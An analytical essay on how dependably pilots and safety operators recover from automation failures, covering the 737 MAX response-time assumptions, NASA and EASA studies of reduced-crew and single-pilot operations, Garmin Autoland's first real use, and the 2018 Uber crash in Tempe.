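According to KNKT, Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. The FAA's guidance on autopilot failures uses the same figure. When testers simulate such a failure in climb, cruise or descent, they wait at least three seconds *after* the pilot would recognise it before starting to recover. The aircraft must still be controllable without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force. The delay is meant to cover slow pilots, so it protects them only if most real pilots act within it.

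The figure had little evidence behind it. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, quote a 1983 article that found no studies to support it, though they also report a suggestion that it came from tests of airline pilots in the 1960s. They measured response times themselves in a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a small propeller aircraft. Each pilot flew alone in a study supposedly about routine autopilot use, and the researchers introduced four failures during the flight. The first experiment had 29 pilots and the second had 24, some of whom had taken part in the first.

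In a *runaway trim* failure, the trim motor keeps running without a command. Pressing the disconnect button could interrupt the motor, but only pulling a circuit breaker stopped it permanently. The table compares this failure with a sudden, uncommanded roll. Medians are in brackets.

| Failure | Average time to first action | Average time to full remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll | 3.17 s (3.11 s) | 7.29 s (3.11 s) |
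| Runaway trim, nose-up | 10.46 s (6.9 s) | 35.4 s (23.5 s) |
| Runaway trim, nose-down | 12.2 s (6.1 s) | 36.4 s (16.1 s) |

Three seconds was a fair estimate for the roll, which was obvious at once, but much too short for runaway trim, which the autopilot at first concealed by moving the elevator the other way. In the nose-down version, which more closely resembles MCAS, 13 of the 24 pilots did not recover. The researchers froze the simulation when these pilots came too close to the ground or flew too fast. A warning tone made no clear difference, and two pilots in the first experiment never heard it.

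These numbers do not transfer directly to an airliner, because the Malibu pilots had no colleague to help them and the real autopilot, which the simulator imitated, would have disconnected when the trim ran away. On the other hand, half the pilots in the second experiment held an airline transport licence, and they did not have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting instruments. At the rate MCAS moved the stabiliser, a pilot who trims after three seconds has 0.81 degrees to undo, while one who takes ten seconds has the full 2.5. The FAA had published the experiment two decades before the MAX entered service.

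### What three flights can establish

One safe landing in three flights is too little evidence to estimate a recovery rate. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The sample was also not random. Two flights came to light because they crashed, and investigators looked closely at the third because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Another crew may have handled the same fault without attracting attention.

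Three flights can still refute the assumption that recovery is dependable. If crews recovered 99 times out of 100, two crashes would normally mean about 200 such sensor faults. But Boeing's records, which KNKT cites, list only 27 reports of a stick shaker going off during or shortly after takeoff on any 737 between 2001 and 2018. The MAX had been in service for less than two years. Some events surely went unreported, but it is hard to believe that the MAX alone had 200.

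The flights do not support simply removing the pilots, because automation caused the emergency and MCAS would have kept pushing the nose down without a crew to pull and trim against it. But the flights are evidence against any safety case that relies on pilots to recover without measuring how dependably they do so. An engineer would not set a valve's failure rate by assuming that the valve works, and Boeing had no better basis for its assumption about pilots.

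### What changed afterwards

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It would activate only if both sensors agreed, it would activate only once for each false reading, and pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column. The last change matters most for recovery, because the crews had first responded by pulling on the column.

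The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, once airlines had installed the new software and a working alert for conflicting sensor readings. It also required MAX pilots to complete simulator training, which MCAS had been meant to make unnecessary.

The assumptions about pilots have been slower to change. In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers that assume pilots will respond quickly to a failure to consider every alert that would accompany it, on the MAX and on other airliners. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action when many alerts sound together. In May 2023 GAMA, an aircraft manufacturers' association, was still working through the recommendations that followed the accidents (GAMA, 2023). Its topics included assumptions about crews, pilot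 response times and how to choose test pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft.

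## How often crews recover, and what famous rescues leave out

The flights described so far drew attention because they ended in a crash, injuries or a remarkable landing, but an estimate of how often crews recover must also include the failures they handle without attracting attention. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, NASA researchers Holbrook and Null (2023) tried to show how common these are by comparing the share of normal flights on which pilots manage a malfunction with the share of accidents that involve human error. NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) expresses this comparison as a ratio of more than 157,000 pilot interventions for every accident to which human error contributes.

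Pilots manage malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights, and human error figures in up to 80% of accidents. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. So for each accident there were 629,000 × 0.2 = 125,800 flights on which pilots managed a malfunction, and on average 0.8 accidents involving human error. The ratio is

629,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000.

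NASA calls this a "thought exercise". Barshi (2023), in *Learning from what goes well*, uses the same inputs but attributes 70% to 80% of accidents to human error. At 70%, the ratio rises to about 180,000.

The exercise responds to a gap in the data. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) points out that the industry collects large amounts of data on errors and very little on what people do right. Designers who rely on such data will see people mainly as a source of failure. Holbrook and Null give the example of a 2016 Uber paper on air taxis, which treated full automation as the safest way to operate.

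### What the 157,000 interventions were

The 20% figure comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), whose members came from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and the pilots' union. The group took it from safety audits, in which observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. It reported that malfunctions were "noted to be a threat" on these flights. NASA later made the much stronger claim that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe". According to the working group, pilots regularly manage malfunctions with checklists written for them, and most malfunctions don't lead to an accident or even an incident.

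The ratio also compares unlike things, because it counts every intervention, however small the danger, but counts an error only if it contributed to an accident. Crews also depart from good practice on flights that end safely. The same audits recorded unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is not properly set up for landing as it nears the runway. Airlines generally want crews to abandon such an approach, but only 3% did. The rest landed safely, most within all the normal limits. A calculation that leaves out harmless deviations like these should also leave out harmless malfunctions.

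Nobody has measured q, the share of malfunctions that would have ended in an accident if the pilots had done nothing. Pilots prevented about 157,000 × q accidents for each accident that involved human error. That is 157 accidents if q is one in a thousand, but only 0.16 if q is one in a million, in which case human error contributed to about six accidents for each one that pilots prevented.

NASA's inputs are more useful for working out what a replacement for the crew would have to achieve. A machine that eliminated every accident involving human error and left all the others unchanged would prevent 0.8 accidents in every 629,000 flights. But it would also face 125,800 malfunctions in those flights. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 (0.8 ÷ 125,800) ended in an accident, the machine would add more accidents than it prevented and be less safe than the crews, even though it made none of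 their errors.

That standard is easier to meet than it looks, because most malfunctions are mild and a machine could handle them with an ordinary checklist, though nearly all the risk comes from the remaining few. But the assumption about human error favors the machine. Accidents that "involve human error" include some in which equipment failed first, such as Air France 447, and removing the pilots would not necessarily have prevented those.

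### Fourteen flights that ended better than expected

Sarter and colleagues studied 14 flights in the detail that NASA's ratio, which covers millions, lacks. With FAA funding, they looked for accidents that had turned out better than expected. Most came from an FAA database of lessons learned and from the airmanship awards of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union. For each flight, they listed what the crew did beyond routine flying and following checklists, then sorted these actions by Rasmussen's levels.

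In 1988 TACA Flight 110, a Boeing 737, lost both engines in heavy rain and hail on its way into New Orleans. The crew were lining up to ditch in a canal when the first officer noticed a grass levee beside it. They flew the airliner slightly sideways to lose speed, a manoeuvre then unheard of in an aircraft that size, and landed on the levee without further damage. In 2008 British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777, lost thrust just before landing at Heathrow, and the captain partly retracted the flaps to extend the glide. The aircraft cleared an antenna array and hit the ground about 1,000 feet short of the runway. All 152 people aboard survived. In 2010 contaminated fuel left Cathay Pacific Flight 780 with one engine stuck at 74% of its rated fan speed and the other barely running. The crew landed at 231 knots, 95 knots faster than normal.

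Cases like these show that crews can recover from novel failures, and anyone designing a system to replace them can draw from them a list of abilities to test. One is inspecting damage, which pilots did on several of the flights by going into the cabin to look at an engine or wing. In 2023, Sarter and colleagues knew of no technology that could inspect an aircraft's structure in flight.

The list is less reliable as a measure of how often crews solve novel problems. Twelve of the 14 flights have at least one action in the knowledge-based category, which is broad. It includes steering United 232 with its engines, but also photographing a damaged engine and using hand signals in a cockpit too noisy for speech. It even includes the Qantas 72 captain's decision to fly without the second autopilot, although a procedure required him to disconnect it.

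Sarter and colleagues also deliberately left out the crews' errors because they were studying positive contributions. Some were serious. In 1988, part of the cabin roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, and the NTSB found that the crew had descended without considering the checklist, which called for limiting speed if the structure was in doubt. On American Airlines Flight 1400 in 2007, the crew interrupted an emergency checklist for non-essential tasks, which prolonged an engine fire, according to the NTSB's statement of probable cause.

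In 2001, Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330, developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew saw a fuel imbalance and pumped fuel from the intact side to the leaking side, where it drained away. Both engines eventually stopped, and the crew glided about 75 miles to an airport in the Azores. The crew of Qantas 32 refused to make a similar transfer. Both flights are listed as rescues, although the Air Transat crew had to recover from a mistake that the Qantas crew avoided.

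The summary of the cases also wrongly credits the Air Transat crew with landing at a flap setting of 5 degrees instead of the 15 degrees specified in the checklist for one failed engine. That crew had lost both engines and landed with no flaps. The detailed account of Southwest Flight 1380, which lost one engine in 2018, shows that its captain chose the 5-degree setting.

### What rescues alone cannot explain

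Holbrook and colleagues retell a story about Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised the Allies on where to armour aircraft during the Second World War. Others had mapped the bullet holes on aircraft that returned and assumed that the areas with the most holes needed protection. Wald realised that the other areas needed armour, because aircraft hit there had not returned. Holbrook and colleagues use the story to criticise safety research that looks only at accidents, but the criticism applies equally to research that looks only at rescues.

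In half of the 14 flights, at least one extra pilot helped the crew, and Sarter and colleagues conclude that two pilots may not always be enough. That is plausible, but long flights routinely carry a relief pilot, and off-duty pilots often travel as passengers. To know whether extra pilots improve the odds of recovery, we would need to know how often they are aboard when a crew fails. We would need the same comparison for military experience, which many of the 14 crews had. Sarter and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to study more accidents to establish that it helps.

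The extra pilots matter for the comparison with machines. If half of a set of famous rescues involved more than the normal crew, the set overstates what two pilots can do and is even weaker evidence of what one pilot can do.

Sarter and colleagues did include some failures in a smaller comparison of five flights that lost both engines.

| Flight | Height when thrust was lost | Pilots in the cockpit | Outcome | Deaths |
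|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 (1988) | 16,500 ft | 3 | Landed on a levee | 0 of 45 |
| SAS 751 (1991) | About 3,000 ft | 3 | Landed in a field | 0 of 129 |
| Air Transat 236 (2001) | 39,000 ft and 33,000 ft | 2 | Glided to an airport | 0 of 306 |
| Tuninter 1153 (2005) | 23,000 ft and 22,000 ft | 2 | Ditched in the sea | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 (2015) | About 1,500 ft | 2 and an observer | Hit a viaduct and crashed into a river | 43 of 58 |

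They observed that in the first three cases the pilots stayed calm and communicated well with each other and with air traffic control. On Tuninter 1153, one pilot began to pray, and the controller's limited English caused delays. On TransAsia 235, the crew acted without cross-checking and delayed their distress call until about a minute before the crash.

Staying calm and communicating well probably help, but five flights are too few to show how much. The researchers knew the outcomes when they rated the crews, which could have biased them toward seeing composure in crews that succeeded and confusion in crews that failed. Their evidence that the TACA crew did not panic came from an interview, which is not available for pilots who died.

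The emergencies also differed considerably. TransAsia 235 had a fault in only one engine, and the crew shut down the other one by mistake. Tuninter 1153 ran out of fuel because mechanics had fitted gauges meant for a smaller aircraft, and these showed plenty of fuel when the tanks were empty. Air Transat 236 could reach the Azores partly because controllers had earlier moved its route about 60 miles south. With so many differences, other explanations fit the five outcomes equally well.

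### Studies that count the failures too

Chandra and colleagues, at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, reviewed five accidents chosen by the FAA. Everyone survived Qantas 72, Qantas 32 and US Airways 1549, and everyone died on Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302. Including the crashes helps, but hand-picked cases still cannot give a recovery rate. The surviving crews had more experience, but they were probably also native English speakers, while the other two crews may not have been. Chandra and colleagues could not separate the effects of experience and language.

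They also looked at less dramatic events. They searched the US reporting system for April 2021 to July 2022 and found 456 records of equipment problems. They dropped 128 with short narratives and read the others in random order until they had 20 in which a malfunction affected, or could have affected, control of the aircraft. Crews had trouble diagnosing the fault in about half of the 20 events. In nearly all of them, the crew could not fix the fault in flight, and most crews diverted or turned back.

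Crews therefore seldom recovered by repairing the fault. This is encouraging for designers of automatic fallbacks, because landing soon at a suitable airport often doesn't require a full diagnosis. But a fallback still needs some way to decide when to stop troubleshooting and divert, and the crews found that decision difficult.

Crews did worse in the 107 older reports that Burian and colleagues reviewed, handling only 25 of those emergencies well. Both sets of reports leave out crews who died.

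Roelen and Wever (2005) studied only accidents. According to Chandra and colleagues, the study covered 476 accidents worldwide from 1990 to 2000 and six types of system failure. Roelen and Wever classed a response as inappropriate if it departed from the manufacturer's manual. For the oldest aircraft, 25% of responses were inappropriate, compared with 4% for the newest.

The drop from 25% to 4% suggests that modern cockpits help crews respond correctly, but neither figure is a recovery rate, because a crew that recovers without an accident never enters the data. The proportion can also change when crews perform no differently. If pilots respond inappropriately in 25 out of 100 accidents, and better engineering then prevents 50 of the other 75, the proportion rises to 25 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues also object that pilots who followed their airline's manual were counted as wrong if it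 contradicted the manufacturer's.

Another study that Chandra and colleagues describe comes closer to measuring how crews respond to each failure. In 1998, the American and European aerospace industry associations examined accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew responded inappropriately. In simplified terms,

accidents per departure = malfunctions per departure × share of malfunctions that crews turn into accidents.

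Over about 20 years, engines became much more reliable, but the accident rate stayed about the same, so crews must have become more likely to turn a malfunction into an accident. If malfunctions became five times rarer, for example, crews must have become five times as likely to turn one into an accident. The associations suggested that this was partly because pilots no longer started their careers as flight engineers, who learned to handle engine problems. Bainbridge predicted this effect, in which more reliable equipment leaves people less prepared for its failures.

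More recent data suggest that both trends are real but affect different systems. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago, 2025), an MIT thesis, analysed final accident and incident reports from 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer aircraft responded appropriately more often. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures were better than in a study of the 1990s, and crews responded appropriately to these failures more often when a cockpit message first alerted them. Responses to failures of instruments, navigation and automatic flight systems were poor in both periods, and cockpit messages did not help much.

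This pattern fits Qantas 72, Air France 447 and the 737 MAX accidents, all of which began with false sensor data. It also complicates the case for removing the pilots. Crews now do best with failures that have clear symptoms and a standard response, which are also the easiest to automate. They do worst when the automation receives bad data, and an autonomous system without pilots would have to rely on the same data.

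### US Airways 1549 and the 35 seconds

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, had just left New York's LaGuardia Airport when it hit a flock of birds at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The crew understood the problem at once, but no checklist covered losing both engines at that height. They used the one for cruising altitude, which was too long to finish. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, well before the checklist called for it. He decided to land on the Hudson River, and did so less than four minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people aboard survived, five of them with serious injuries.

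According to the NTSB, the A320's automatic protection against stalling helped the captain achieve this. As on many of the other flights, the crew and the machine both contributed to the recovery.

The NTSB had pilots test in a simulator whether the crew could have returned to an airport. When the pilots turned towards a runway immediately after losing thrust, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. But they knew in advance what would happen and how they would respond. The NTSB also tried one return with a 35-second delay, and it failed. The delay allowed for the time a real crew would need to recognise the bird strike and choose a course of action.

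The 8 successes measure how well pilots can carry out a decision already made for them. Even then, a return was far from safe. With only 15 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 27% to 79%, and a failed attempt could have ended among the buildings of New York. The single delayed run is not enough to estimate a rate, but it was the only one that included time for the crew to decide, during which an aircraft without thrust keeps losing height. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival.

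The same mistake could easily distort a comparison between a crew and a machine. Suppose a developer starts the software at the moment of the bird strike, with instructions to find the nearest runway for a gliding aircraft. The software might reach LaGuardia more often than the crew would have, but only because the developer had done the diagnosis for it. A fair test would require the software to detect the loss of thrust itself and include cases where an engine recovers or only one has failed. If the software still made a good decision within two or three seconds, that would be a real advantage over a crew that needs 35 seconds.

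## Flying airliners with one pilot: simulator trials and the European safety study

Every airliner crew described so far had at least two pilots, and extra pilots helped in several of the rescues. Manufacturers and airlines are now considering two proposals for smaller crews. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots share the takeoff and landing, but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In *single-pilot operations*, the cockpit has only one pilot from takeoff to landing.

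European rules require two pilots at the controls of any airliner with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA, the European regulator. Pilots sometimes fly alone for short periods. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, note that one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to wake up fully. The cruise proposal would extend the time alone to two to two and a half hours. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turn, and the proposal aims to reduce how many pilots these flights need.

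### Who wants fewer pilots, and who objects

Cost was the original reason for wanting to fly airliners with one pilot. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, adds that a possible shortage of pilots is now a reason too, and places the idea in a long trend toward smaller crews. The de Havilland Comet of 1952 had a crew of four, the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had three, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 has two.

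In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues argue that smaller crews could save money without reducing safety if airlines introduce them properly. Matessa worked for Rockwell Collins, which makes cockpit electronics. Harris (2023) writes in *Single-pilot airline operations* that most major aircraft manufacturers are working on single-pilot aircraft. The manufacturers have a commercial interest because airlines would pay for an aircraft that needs fewer pilots.

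The pilots' unions have an interest too, because their members' jobs are at stake. ALPA, the American union, set out its objections in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024). It argues elsewhere that a lone pilot would have too much work and that the results could be catastrophic if that pilot became incapacitated. It also accuses the industry of cutting crews simply to save money.

ALPA made a similar case in the late 1960s, when it wanted a third crew member on the Boeing 737. Boeing responded with an early version of the equivalent-level-of-safety test. According to *The FAA Transport Airplane Directorate perspective on single pilot transports* (Boyd, 2012), Boeing showed that two pilots on a 737 had less work than three crew members on the older 727. Two-pilot airliners went on to fly safely, so there is reason to treat the union's present warnings with some caution. But the earlier change still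 left one pilot to check the other and take over if necessary. Flying with one pilot removes that safeguard, and comparing workloads would not measure the loss.

### NASA's trials in a 737 simulator

NASA and the FAA tested the effect of crew size directly by comparing three arrangements in a Boeing 737-800 simulator with an ordinary cockpit and no new technology. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a simulated trip from Denver to Albuquerque, and a live controller handled the radio.

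- *Two pilots* worked together throughout.
- In a *reduced crew*, one pilot sat in the cockpit with sight and hearing blocked. After a failure, this pilot had to wait two minutes before helping.
- A *single pilot* flew alone.

The six failures were a hydraulic leak, false airspeed readings, a fuel leak, the loss of both engine-driven generators, a broken drive shaft and runaway rudder trim. No alert appeared at first in two of them, and the autopilot was unavailable in another two.

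The hydraulic leak shows most clearly how the crews worked. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues analysed six runs for each crew arrangement. Two-pilot crews took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist, while the other arrangements took about three minutes. The two-minute wait explains most of the difference for reduced crews. Single pilots were slow because the failure had disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while searching the handbook.

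Two of the six single pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other forgot to fly the aircraft while working on the problem, and it descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before the pilot read in the checklist that a second autopilot was available. Controllers had already cleared that descent, but the pilot had not meant to start it.

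In one reduced crew, the first officer had the checklist open but did not tell the returning captain which steps remained. The captain assumed the first part was complete, and the crew never switched off an overheating pump. On Lion Air 610, one pilot also failed to pass on information the other needed.

All 18 hydraulic runs ended in a safe landing, but this is weak evidence of equal safety. If single pilots crashed in 39% of such emergencies, all six single-pilot runs would still end safely 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The lost altitude and missed steps are more informative because they show how much margin the crews had left.

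In the hydraulic runs, pilots' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the crew arrangements. However, *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), which summarises NASA's overview of the trials, reports that single pilots had significantly more work across the failures as a whole. Single pilots dropped tasks and made errors, although two-pilot and reduced crews made errors too. ALPA cites the overview as evidence that single-pilot flying compromises safety.

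Pilots generally rated safety after a failure as unacceptable when they flew alone. They had a professional stake in the answer, so their ratings deserve less weight than how they flew. They were more open to reduced crews than the union's position suggests, and thought resting in flight could help with fatigue.

### Noticing a false airspeed

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Collins and colleagues, 2017) describes the test closest to Air France 447. On a 737, a message appears when the two pilots' airspeed displays disagree. If a false reading keeps rising, a loud "clacker" then warns that the aircraft is flying too fast. The quieter message gives pilots reason to doubt the clacker, but a pilot who misses it may slow down an aircraft that was flying at the right speed.

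Etherington, Kramer and colleagues cite that test in *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures* as evidence that airspeed failures still confuse airline pilots. Having two pilots does not always prevent the mistake. In a later NASA experiment, the same researchers gave 12 two-pilot crews a blocked airspeed probe. One crew believed the false overspeed warning and descended, and the aircraft then did fly too fast. Better displays helped more than experience alone. With a diagram of which data had failed and a shorter checklist, crews finished the checklist in a median of 2.5 minutes, down from 6.6. Software might therefore replace part of what a second pilot contributes, but the experiment did not test pilots flying alone.

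### The European safety study

EASA commissioned a larger study after manufacturers approached it about both proposals. The Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, carried it out with the consultancy Deep Blue. The final reports are dated June 2025. The main question was whether one pilot in cruise could provide an equivalent level of safety to two.

The researchers listed the situations a crew may have to manage, from an engine failure to an unruly passenger. For each, they compared two pilots at the controls with one pilot flying while the other slept. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the airlines' association IATA and two pilots' associations among those consulted. The subject was so sensitive that the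 planned public closing event became a restricted meeting of 28 people.

Sudden, complete incapacitation is very rare, but milder impairment may not be. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include tiredness. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers knew of no device that could do as well across all kinds of impairment.

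In American accident data from the 1980s, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Accident records may miss charter pilots who felt ill, recovered and landed, which would exaggerate the difference.

People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called *sleep inertia*. Under the cruise proposal, the pilot flying therefore cannot count on immediate help from the sleeping pilot. The hardest case is a sudden loss of cabin pressure, because at 35,000 feet people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. Zon and Roelen doubted that a sleeping pilot could wake, understand the danger and put on a mask within 15 seconds.

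The simulator evidence on waking was more favourable. In an Airbus A320 simulator, crews who had just ended a rest period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test how a pilot woken by a fire would respond. In 80% of the crews, the pilot left alone reported high fatigue, and several of these pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

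A second pilot catches slips and bad decisions. In an Airbus A350 simulator, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Software could check predictable tasks, but the researchers found no way to check all the decisions a pilot might make.

The flying pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than many people can comfortably go without a toilet. If the pilot urgently needed one, the aircraft might have nobody fit to fly it for a few minutes.

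The economic case was weaker than the manufacturers' ambitions suggest. Zon and Roelen assumed that regulators would keep the existing limits on pilots' working hours, so they expected airlines to gain little from paying for new systems and training. That assumption excludes much of the possible saving, since longer duty periods could let two pilots fly routes that now need three or four.

### One pilot for the whole flight

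Roelen and van Droogenbroeck looked at single-pilot operations in less depth and without experiments. They rejected the simplest option, applying the rules for small aircraft to large ones. Some small jets already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for them, partly because they carry fewer people.

Airlines could also train a flight attendant or other employee as a backup, but that person would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. A pilot on the ground could help instead. If each ground pilot assisted only one aircraft, the airline would save nothing. If each watched several, they might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded. Ground support would also depend on a secure radio link.

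The remaining option is to replace the second pilot with automation. Since the only pilot might collapse at any moment, including during takeoff, the aircraft would have to be able to finish the flight by itself. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that the pilot would then add value by making decisions when something unforeseen happens. This is an extreme form of Bainbridge's irony. The pilot would spend almost an entire career watching a machine that can fly without help, and would be needed only for problems its designers had not anticipated.

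They also judged that current automation could not match a pilot's decisions in an unpredictable emergency. They based this judgment on published research and tested no recent AI system, so it is an informed opinion about the cockpits of the time and doesn't show what newer software can do.

### Not shown to be as safe

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" with one pilot at the controls during cruise. EASA adopted this conclusion, but only for current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research.

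This does not show that the arrangement is less safe. Manufacturers told the researchers that new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with failures, but did not explain how. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work, and repeatedly said so. Niedermeier and Buch (2025) acknowledge in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* that the A350 experiment was also too small to measure how often anything would go wrong.

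Some of the evidence suggests that flying with one pilot would be less safe. With current equipment, a lone pilot's incapacitation would probably go unnoticed for longer, and nobody would check that pilot's decisions. The proposal would also give pilots more chances to sleep, but the study could not determine whether they would be better rested for the landing. Nobody has combined these effects into one estimate, so the overall change in risk is unknown.

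Counting accidents can't settle the matter in advance. Suppose that an airline wants to show, with 95% confidence, that flights with one pilot have an accident rate no higher than p. If it completes n flights without an accident, it needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 / p.

At the 2007 to 2016 jet accident rate of one per 629,000 flights, n is about 1.9 million. The cruise proposal would need even more flights, because only some accidents begin in cruise. Regulators have to decide long before anyone has flown that many, so they depend on analysis and simulation of the actual systems. The missing details therefore mattered a great deal, and the burden of proof falls on the manufacturers, who would otherwise benefit from providing no evidence.

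EASA responded by shifting the focus of its rulemaking to a "smart cockpit", with tools to reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. Airlines would first use these tools with two pilots aboard, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if the tools proved beneficial there. This is a sensible way to find out how often an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot, since the other pilot can notice. Regulators will learn less about novel failures, which are too rare to occur often in a few years of service.

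### Did anyone test a failure with no procedure?

None of these experiments appears to have included a novel failure of the aircraft. NASA's hydraulic leak and false airspeed each had a checklist. The A350 experiment used a double hydraulic failure because that failure produced a long list of actions and messages on the central monitor. The same experiment's medical emergency came closer to a novel failure, since no rule fixed when the lone pilot should wake the other one, but the aircraft had no fault. Pilots who woke the other pilot early had less work later.

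NASA's crews sometimes had to go beyond the checklist. It did not mention that losing the generators also affects cabin pressure, and two-pilot crews had more combined knowledge for working out such side effects. Some crews used uneven thrust to help balance the fuel. These observations fit the rescues in which extra pilots helped. However, the trials did not include failures for which no checklist applies, where a single pilot's judgement would matter most, so they do not measure how much worse a lone pilot would do in those cases.

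Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested the automation more severely. In simulators running the real software of two recently certified aircraft, they blocked the three airspeed probes one after another. After the third failure, one aircraft switched to a speed calculated from other data and warned the pilots. The other wrongly reported that the only correct display had failed, and its automation kept following the false speed. During a descent, the automation kept adding power until the aircraft exceeded its design limits. Because the two aircraft responded so differently to the same failure, a regulator would have to test each aircraft's software separately before letting it replace a pilot.

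### An automatic landing near Denver

Some small aircraft already have a system, Garmin's Autoland, that can take over if the pilot becomes incapacitated. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio and lands. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air, a small twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system landed the plane safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It broadcast an automatic radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. But the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the two pilots aboard had put on oxygen masks and were fully able to fly. It said the system had switched itself on because of the loss of cabin pressure, and the pilots chose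 to leave it on and monitor it.

The landing is good evidence that a machine can carry out a whole diversion in real conditions, which any single-pilot airliner would have to be able to do. However, Garmin had foreseen a loss of pressure and designed the system to respond to it, and the aircraft could still fly normally. The pilots also oversaw the system and were ready to take back control. The mistaken radio message is a small example of the problem that troubled the European researchers, because the system could not detect that its pilots were well.

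## Driverless cars that stop or call for help

An airliner in trouble has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, but a car can usually stop within seconds, so developers of driverless cars have built their fallbacks around stopping, often along with asking a person for help. Incidents in 2018, 2023 and 2025 show how such fallbacks can fail, although driverless cars now have a much better crash record than human drivers.

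### Tempe, 2018: an overseer who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the car's software classified each object, assigned it a likely goal and predicted its path from its earlier positions. The software discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian.

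| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
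| 1.5 | 44 mph | Returned to "unknown object" and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Placed a bicycle directly in the car's path and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

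Without the one-second delay, the car would probably still have hit the woman, but much more slowly. It was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres, but brakes take a moment to reach full force.

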